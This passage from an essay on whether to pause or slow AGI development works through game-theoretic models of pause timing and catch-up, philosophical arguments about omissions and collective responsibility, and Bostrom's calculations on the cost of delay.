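where m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard from the existing model while work on its successor has stopped. Gan measures knowledge by its effect. Gaining m multiplies all later hazard by e^(−m), so m = 0.0861 removes about 8.3 per cent of it.

At the start of Gan's scenario, A is 1.386 and w is only 0.00235, because the first model is not very dangerous. The first month's pause is worth

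0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235 ≈ 0.117.

Since the hazard falls slightly during the month as people learn, the exact reduction in cumulative hazard is 0.112, from 1.386 to 1.274. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 72 per cent.

The estimated benefit is smaller for someone who puts the original risk at 10 per cent. If A and w shrink in proportion and m stays the same, a month's pause lowers the risk from 10 to 9.2 per cent. People who accept the same formula could reasonably disagree about whether that reduction is worth delaying new medicines by a month.

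A pause can come too late. The table repeats the calculation for later dates in the 18 months, using Gan's assumed hazards.

| Pause starts in month | Hazard ahead (A) | Hazard avoided (m × A) | Hazard of waiting (w) | Value of a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| 12 | 1.23 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 15.9 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| 18 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | −0.60 |

Near the end, the existing model is already dangerous and little of the hazard is left to prevent. Pausing then just prolongs the time people spend with that model. The formula assumes they keep running it during the pause. If they could switch it off, w would be much smaller and a late pause would be worth more.

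A pause can also come too early, if safety research on weak models teaches little about strong ones. Amodei made this argument against a pause in 2023. Gan tests a version of it in which safety research becomes three times as productive over the 18 months and half of what people learn at the start no longer applies by the end. The best time to begin a one-year pause is then month 9.2, which lowers the risk from 75 to 27 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for starting at once. Pausing too early loses much less of the benefit than pausing too late in this scenario, but it begins with AI that can automate its own engineering, so the result doesn't establish whether a pause in 2023 would have been worthwhile.

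If safety research achieves nothing, a slowdown that delays the finish by a year raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend longer with dangerous AI models. With the same assumption, a one-year pause at the start lowers the probability by 4.7 points, because developers resume with more chips and rush through the dangerous stages. This odd result also assumes that rushing doesn't make each step more dangerous, which people who worry about compute overhang would dispute.

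### What comes from the model and what was put in

Some of these results don't depend on the exact numbers. If chips accumulate while AI models don't improve, the time a cheater needs to catch up must shrink. A pause lowers risk only if the knowledge gained prevents more risk than the wait adds. The conclusion that a late pause is worth less than an early one is nearly as general, but it can reverse for a time if the productivity of safety research grows fast enough.

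Most of Gan's figures, including the 18 months, the 75 per cent risk and the follower's one-year catch-up time, are judgements taken from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes, so Gan sets it to make a one-year pause cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent, matching the project's guess about what a strict system of safety assessments would achieve. The simulation is therefore not evidence that a pause would reduce the risk by that much.

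Before any safety work, the most capable model in the scenario is about 57 times as dangerous as a proposed monthly limit on risk would allow. Bringing it under the limit takes nearly six halvings of the hazard. If all compute is devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the full reduction takes 17.2 months, which fits within the 30 months available if a rival allows a year's delay. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both the limit and the 30-month deadline.

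The agreement's limit of 18.9 months is even less secure, because the risks in the game are milder than those in the simulation. When Gan uses the simulation's risks, a race is so deadly that a country that caught its rival cheating would rather let the rival win than race. The threat to resume development is then not believable, and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. After six months of safety research the threat becomes believable, and the agreement can hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the agreement can hold only until month 0.1.

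### How long could one country or company hold back?

The third premise of the inevitability argument is that someone else will replace whoever holds back. For countries, Gan answers that a leader six months ahead can stop for about a year, twice its lead, because a follower slows down when it has less to copy. But Gan's model takes the year as an input, and the figure fits China poorly. To match it, Gan has to assume that the follower's own research achieves only what 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would, while China has about 14 per cent as much AI compute as the United States.

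If Chinese researchers use their chips as well as American researchers use theirs, Gan's sensitivity tests imply a catch-up time of roughly eight months. An agreement to pause would then last about four months. After that, it would need cheaper monitoring or better terms to continue. If the rival had equal compute but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement could begin at the assumed cost of monitoring.

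The leading country can hold back for longer by slowing its research than by stopping it. If the United States and China each devote half their compute to improving AI, China's half equals about 7 per cent of total US compute. The United States could cut its research compute to that level and still match what China could do without copying. By Gan's formula, this would stretch the 18 months to about 30. But the American lead would shrink almost to nothing over that period, leaving no time to respond to a surprise.

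The slowdown could also backfire. In the simulation, a cap on monthly risk that applies only to the leader raises the worldwide chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 per cent, because it slows the leader most when models are most dangerous and lets a less careful rival catch up then.

In Gan's main scenario, a follower that cheats throughout a three-year pause overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first. In that case, the temporary lead matters only if the follower can do something decisive with it. A follower with as much compute as China has might not fall behind again so easily.

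A company that pauses has less time than a country before rivals catch up, because its rivals have similar chips and are often only a few months behind. By the same formula, a company three months behind with equal compute would catch a leader that had stopped in about two and a half months, even without copying anything.

However, the rivals might slow down a little. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that each put half their compute into research to improve AI. If one almost stops, the other two cut their share to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. It would fall to 6 per cent if all three followed the best common rule.

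At 35 per cent, the rivals finish in about 20 months instead of 18, so one company's near-total restraint delays the most advanced AI by only two months. The common rule would delay it by more than four years, though no country could follow it for that long with a foreign rival close behind. If the companies could delay for at most a year, the best common rule would still leave a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

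On 29 September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls and outside audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan argues that it won't slow the race, because each company still gains as much from speeding up. Safety work could even make companies go faster. In the model, if all three companies raise the share of compute they use for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, they also raise the share for capabilities research from 50 to 75 per cent, taking the compute from customers. The risk still falls, from 75 to about 54 per cent, but the most advanced AI arrives sooner.

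## Whether doing nothing counts as a choice

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast, but few have done anything to slow it, and Congress has passed no law that would. The claim that Americans are choosing AGI by doing nothing could mean three things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | What would make it true |
|---|---|
| Inaction affects AGI | If someone had acted, AGI would arrive at a different time or in a different way |
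| Inaction is a choice | That person knew this and was able to act |
| Someone is responsible | That person had a duty to act, and either chose not to or should have known better |

People often affect AGI without choosing to. The millions who filled the web with text helped make language models possible, but hardly any of them knew it. Schmid (2016), in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, recounts an example from the philosopher Virginia Held. Someone who throws a bomb through a window is responsible for killing the person inside, even without knowing that anyone was home, but someone who rings a doorbell without knowing it is wired to a bomb is not responsible for the resulting death. The people who wrote old web pages are like the person who rings the doorbell. Members of Congress in late 2026 can't claim the same ignorance, because the heads of the companies building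 AI have told them it is dangerous.

### If no one can slow AGI, no one chose its date

The claim that no one can slow AGI conflicts with the claim that inaction is a choice. If no one can slow AGI, it arrives on the same date whether or not people try to slow it, so their inaction can't have helped set that date.

People can make decisions that have no effect. John Locke described a man who wakes up in a locked room with a friend he has been longing to see. He stays willingly and never tries the door, but he couldn't have left. If restraint was bound to fail, a government that decided against it is in the same position. The decision may show poor judgement, but it didn't bring AGI any closer.

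The best way to fix this argument is to say that people can change how AGI arrives but not when. If it were going to arrive in 2030 whatever anyone did, people could still influence which company builds it, how well that company guards it against theft, how thoroughly it is tested, and who shares in the wealth it creates. Inaction would then be a choice about those things.

This view is consistent, but many ways of making AGI safer take time. Amodei's proposed 60-to-90-day wait before a company uses a new model in its research would affect when AGI arrives as well as how. A government that can make every company test its models can also make every company wait. The revised argument works best for measures that cause no delay, such as sharing the profits more widely.

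Another way to resolve this is to distinguish what one person can do from what many can do together. Perhaps no individual can delay AGI by even a day, while a few governments acting together could delay it by years. The claim that no one can slow AGI would then be true only of people acting alone. This seems closer to the real situation, but it raises the question of how much anyone is to blame for a failure to act together.

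### Forced options

In *The Will to Believe*, the American philosopher William James calls a choice forced when there is no third possibility. The choice between going out with an umbrella and going out without one isn't forced, because you can stay at home, but the choice between accepting a particular truth and going without it is. James argues that in some cases leaving a question open is itself a decision, and carries the same risk of missing the truth as answering it.

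James was defending religious belief, but Princeton University's *The Will to Believe*, a commentary on the essay, applies the idea to action. "Do this now or don't" is always a forced option, because declining amounts to choosing not to. Congress either limits AI development this year or it doesn't, and a committee that postpones a bill to study it has left development alone for that year. The choice between joining PauseAI and joining its opponents isn't forced, because a citizen can do neither.

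An option can be forced without anyone making a choice. No government limited large language models in 1995, but none of them chose not to, because the question had never come up. For James, a genuine option must also be live, meaning that each possibility has at least some appeal to the person deciding. A minister who is certain that nothing can slow AI won't seriously consider a limit, even one that would work.

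Such certainty can be self-fulfilling. Later in the essay, James describes a few robbers who loot a whole train of brave passengers because the robbers can count on one another, while each passenger fears that nobody will back him up. If every passenger expected the others to resist, they would all resist, and nobody would try to rob trains. Governments might be in the same position if each would hold back as long as it expected the others to, as in the stag hunt in Gan's model. In Gan's prisoner's dilemma, however, confidence in the others doesn't help, because each government does better by racing whatever the others do.

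### Who is doing nothing?

"Doing nothing" about AI can mean not restraining it or not building it. Training a model takes thousands of deliberate acts, so if everyone at the AI companies did nothing tomorrow, nobody would finish the next model. A company head who carries on as usual is therefore actively developing AI, unlike a citizen who does the same, and restraint by the company would be the omission.

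The British philosopher Philippa Foot thought it generally worse to start a harmful sequence of events, or keep one going, than to allow one to run its course. In her examples, rescuers are rushing to save five people from the tide. Foot thought it permissible for them to leave one person elsewhere to die, but not to drive over someone stuck on the road to reach the five in time. By this standard, a company that trains a dangerous model starts something harmful, and a government that fails to stop the company only allows the harm.

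Warren Quinn, an American philosopher, thought that some people who do nothing should be judged as if they had acted. In a 1989 paper he imagined a train running on automatic towards a man trapped on the track. The driver could brake but doesn't, because the train is on its way to save five people. Quinn groups this with killing because the driver wants the train to keep going. In a variation, the driver has left the controls to treat five injured passengers, and stays with them after learning about the man on the track. Quinn thinks this driver merely allows the death, because the driver doesn't need the train to keep moving.

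A government that leaves AI alone because it wants its own companies to win resembles a train driver who refuses to brake for a man on the track, while one that is occupied with a war resembles a driver who is busy treating passengers. If the White House resists a slowdown to protect economic growth, as Sanders believes, it is closer to the driver who refuses to brake, so it needs a stronger justification. It might have one, because many of the people AI endangers could also benefit from it, whereas the man on the track gains nothing from the train's journey.

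According to La Vie des idées' *The Meaning of Killing* (2017), the British philosopher Jonathan Glover argues that the difference between causing a death and allowing one has no moral weight in itself. He concludes that people should perhaps worry as much about the deaths they ignore, such as those from poverty and road accidents, as about those they cause. On this view, a government that knowingly allows an AI disaster it could prevent is as much to blame as a government that knowingly causes one. But the same reasoning also applies to a government that delays a cure for cancer by slowing AI.

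### "If I don't, someone else will"

The third premise of the inevitability argument is also a common personal excuse. In his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", Glover considers a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist thinks it would be better if nobody did this work but points out, correctly, that someone else would take the job. Glover notes that a hired killer could say the same (*Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, Polish translation, 2003).

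Glover judges acts by their consequences, so he would see nothing wrong with a scientist taking a weapons research job if refusing it really changed nothing. But he argues that refusing usually changes something. The scientist could do more useful work elsewhere, and refusing on principle might make weapons research less respectable. The effect on respectability is small for an obscure scientist but could be large for someone as famous as Bertrand Russell.

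The head of a leading AI company is famous in this way, and rivals don't replace a company instantly. In Gan's model of three companies, if one company holds back almost completely, the most advanced AI arrives two months later, which is a small difference but not zero. Anthropic also gives a different excuse, that AI is more likely to go well if Anthropic helps to build it. Glover's points about replacement don't answer that excuse, because Anthropic is claiming that its participation makes things better.

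People often answer Glover's scientist by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover thinks this doesn't help, because a fair description of the act must include the fact that someone else would take the job, and the question then gives the same answer as before. Ignoring what others will do can also be dangerous. A country in a nuclear stand-off might disarm alone because it reasons that everyone should disarm, and be destroyed.

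Some people would refuse the job whatever the consequences. Glover names this attitude after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that lies might come into the world, but not through him. Glover admires such people but thinks the principle can put a person's own moral purity ahead of other people's lives. An engineer who resigns from an AI company might be acting on this principle, or might hope the resignation will alarm the public, which is a reason based on consequences.

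A citizen may excuse inaction by saying that one person is too small to matter. Glover replies with a story about 100 hungry bandits who raid a village. Each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. A week later the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, and every bandit goes home with a clear conscience, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm to the villagers. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), course notes on Glover's paper, gives pollution as a typical case of this problem.

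Suppose pressure from a million citizens leads to a law that delays AGI by a year. If every bit of pressure helps a little, each citizen accounts for about 32 seconds of the delay. A vote in Congress is different, because a bill either passes or fails and most citizens make no difference to the result. Glover accepts that someone who knew a vote couldn't affect the result would need another reason to cast it. But nobody knows this in advance, and a one-in-a-million chance of causing a year's delay also gives an average delay of about 32 seconds.

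### Can an unorganised group be responsible?

In 1970 Held asked whether a random collection of people can be morally responsible for failing to act. Schmid discusses a version of Held's best-known case, in which a few strangers on a subway train watch a man beat someone up. The attacker is stronger than any one of them, but any two together could stop him, and nobody acts. Held thinks the group is responsible for failing to act, and that the responsibility falls on every member, though perhaps not equally.

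Held treats cases differently when the right action isn't obvious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* describes her example of three pedestrians who find an injured man in a collapsed building. They can't agree on what to do first, so they do nothing. Held blames them for not organising themselves well enough to decide. According to the encyclopedia, this is puzzling because what he needed was one sensible person to take charge.

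AI is more like the collapsed building than the subway, because people who want to slow it disagree about how to do so. By Held's reasoning, humanity might not be responsible for failing to adopt a particular treaty but could still be responsible for having no way to decide on one. The employees who signed the July letter asked for something like such a way to decide when they called for tools to control the pace of AI without saying how fast it should go.

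Eight billion people can't organise as easily as three pedestrians, though. Petersson (2007), in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, imagines a man who dies under a girder that any two people could have lifted. His death depended on every pair of people failing to lift it, including people who had never heard of him. Petersson would blame only a group that could have helped and knowingly chose not to. Most people alive today have no realistic way to influence an AI treaty, so they are no more to blame for its absence than distant strangers are for the man's death.

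Schmid adds that someone who tries to organise the others and fails has done nothing wrong. This applies to a citizen who campaigns for a limit and loses. It applies only partly to a company head who calls for a joint slowdown, because the company is still developing the technology, while the subway passengers take no part in the beating. Asking rivals to slow down makes the company less to blame for the lack of an agreement, but doesn't excuse what it goes on to build.

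Governments and companies can't use being unorganised as an excuse. Radenovic (2024) quotes Held's later view that "states and corporations are among the first candidates for group responsibility", though Radenovic thinks Held divided groups up too quickly. According to the encyclopedia, such organisations have procedures for making decisions and keep their identity as members come and go. The American government is a difficult case, because the House, 41 senators or the president can each block a bill and blame the others. But it has a decision-making procedure and uses it to limit other technologies.

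### Omission bias

Many people judge harmful omissions less harshly than harmful acts, even where Foot's distinction gives them little reason to. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) call it omission bias when someone prefers harm from inaction to lesser harm from action.

The psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron tested this in 1990 with an imaginary flu that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would kill some children. They asked people how many vaccine deaths they would tolerate before refusing to vaccinate their own child. Anyone who only wanted the child to survive should have accepted any number below 10. Most people set a much lower limit, and the average among those who were reluctant was about 5.

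In 1991 Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Baron asked people to judge a tennis player who wants his opponent to fall ill before a match. He knows that the opponent is allergic to an ingredient in the restaurant's salad dressing. In one version, the player recommends the dressing. In the other, the opponent orders it first, and the player says nothing. His intention and the result are the same in both, but many people thought he was worse when he recommended it. People who judged omissions more gently also tended to say that omissions don't cause outcomes.

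If restricting AI counts as acting and leaving it alone counts as an omission, an official with the average reluctance in the vaccine study would accept a restriction only if it prevented about twice as much harm as it caused. Under the Sanders and Casar ban, companies would need a charter to build advanced AI, so the official would have to act to let development continue, and the same bias would favour restraint. If officials judge AI as people judged the vaccine, whether a law allows or bans development by default could matter as much as the evidence about a particular model.

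The experiments don't prove that every such preference is a mistake. Quinn would say that a person has a stronger claim not to be killed than to be saved, and some parents may have been following a similar rule. That reasoning is less convincing in the vaccine case, because the same child bears the risks of both the vaccine and the disease.

### Reversing the question

A related bias favours whatever already exists. Bostrom and Ord cite a study of Californian electricity customers, some with reliable supplies and others with frequent cuts. Researchers offered both groups six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 per cent of the customers with reliable power chose to keep what they had, and only 5.7 per cent wanted the cheaper, less reliable service. But 58 per cent of the customers with unreliable power also chose to keep what they had, and only 5.8 per cent wanted the more reliable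 service.

Bostrom and Ord propose a reversal test to detect status quo bias. Someone who thinks increasing something would be bad is asked whether reducing it would be good. If they think that would be bad too, they must believe the present amount is about right, and they should explain why. Only a few of the possible amounts can be close to the best, so it would be a coincidence if the present amount were one of them.

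Someone who opposes slowing AI should therefore say whether governments ought to speed it up, for instance by subsidising training runs, and the same question applies in reverse to someone who opposes speeding it up. People who answer yes pass the test, whether they are accelerationists or want a pause. Only those who reject both changes have to explain why the present speed is right. That speed resulted from competition between a few companies, and nobody chose it by weighing medical benefits against the risk of extinction.

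The test has good answers. Bostrom and Ord accept that the disadvantages of making a change can outweigh its benefits, and that a change may not be worth the risk if there is little to gain and much to lose. A defender of the present speed could say that subsidies would waste money and that limits would require intrusive inspections. Those objections would count against the measures without showing that the present speed is ideal.

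The speed of AI development also keeps changing, so it is unclear what "the present speed" is. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall seven times as fast in 2026. Preserving the status quo could mean keeping AI to its 2025 pace, which would require strict limits, or letting the companies continue as they are. Bostrom and Ord designed a double reversal test for this kind of ambiguity, and it can be applied in both directions.

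Suppose AI development speeds up by itself and a government imposes limits to restore the old pace. Later the acceleration fades, and keeping the limits would push development below the old pace. Someone who would keep them anyway has a reason to support slowing AI even if it had never sped up. Now suppose an earthquake in Taiwan halves the supply of chips and governments pay to restore the old pace. Once the factories recover, continuing to pay would push development above the old pace. Someone who would keep paying anyway has a reason to support speeding AI up today. Someone who would end both measures wants AI to develop at exactly the old pace and still has to explain why.

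### What a year's delay costs

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is a little over 0.7 per cent of everyone alive.

Suppose that AGI would prevent every death from the day it arrived. About 0.7 per cent of living people would then die because of a year's delay. Extinction would kill everyone, so the delay would have to reduce the chance of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points, for example from 10 per cent to 9.3 per cent, to save as many people as it loses.

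By Glover's reasoning, if a million campaigners won a year's delay, each would account for about 62 of the deaths it caused. If the delay also reduced the chance of extinction by one percentage point, each would also account for about 82 lives saved on average.

At the rate of learning Gan assumes, a month's pause reduces a 10 per cent risk by 0.8 percentage points, about 14 times the 0.06 points needed to break even. If safety research achieved nothing, the delay would lead to deaths without preventing any.

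The calculation favours AGI, because no technology would prevent every death at once. If AGI prevented half of all deaths, the break-even would be 0.35 points. The calculation also counts each death equally. If AGI cured diseases without stopping ageing, and gave the people it saved another ten years on average, the break-even in years of life would be less than 0.2 points, because extinction would take about 40 years from the average person. However, a delay could leave people exposed for longer to pandemics or wars that AGI might help to prevent, which would raise the break-even.

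Bostrom reaches more impatient conclusions. He assumes that superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, with a life expectancy of about 1,400 years instead of 40 more years. Launching it immediately would then increase life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. That compares launching now with never launching. When people can wait for safer AI, Bostrom's basic model recommends launching once the risk has fallen to

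(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate afterwards, and r is the yearly rate at which safety research reduces the risk. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5 per cent, and m₁ at 1/1,400. The table shows how long his formula says to wait.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
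| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

Waiting is pointless if safety research is very slow, and a long wait is unnecessary if it is very fast.

The death rate of 2.5 per cent makes short delays look too costly. At that rate about 200 million people would die next year, more than three times the real number. With a rate of 0.7 per cent and a risk that falls by a tenth each year, the formula recommends waiting at least a little whenever the risk is above 6 per cent, compared with 19 per cent in Bostrom's version. (The real rate will rise as the people now alive get older, so his figure is more reasonable for delays of decades.)

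Bostrom advises moving quickly towards AGI and then perhaps pausing briefly before using it widely, when researchers can study the finished system. That requires somebody to be able to stop just when the rewards are closest, and Bostrom notes that the leading developer is only a few months ahead. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

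People also have different interests in when AGI is launched. Bostrom points out that someone old or seriously ill has more to gain from an early launch than someone young and healthy. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, but that people who care only about their own survival should accept a higher one. A company head may therefore be choosing a risk that many other people would refuse.

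### If future generations count

These calculations leave out everyone not yet born. If, for each person alive today, ten future people will exist only if humanity survives, extinction means the loss of eleven times as many lives, and the break-even for a year's delay falls from 0.7 to about 0.06 points.

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom considered a much larger future in which humanity settles other galaxies. Every year of delay wastes starlight that could have supported enormous numbers of people. But galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay loses only a tiny fraction of the total, while extinction loses all of it. He calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By that calculation, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by even a ten-millionth of a percentage point. In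 the 2026 paper, Bostrom says that very long delays can be worthwhile on this view if they make extinction less likely, but he left the view out of his models because he wanted to study the interests of people who already exist.

Counting future generations doesn't automatically favour a pause, because a pause might never end. Bostrom warns that a short moratorium could become a permanent ban, or that enforcing it could lead to a totalitarian government. Suppose that humanity can reach a vast future only with superintelligence, and that a one-year pause has a 1 per cent chance of becoming permanent. To be worthwhile, the pause would have to reduce the risk of extinction by at least one percentage point, which is more than the 0.7 points needed if only people alive today count.
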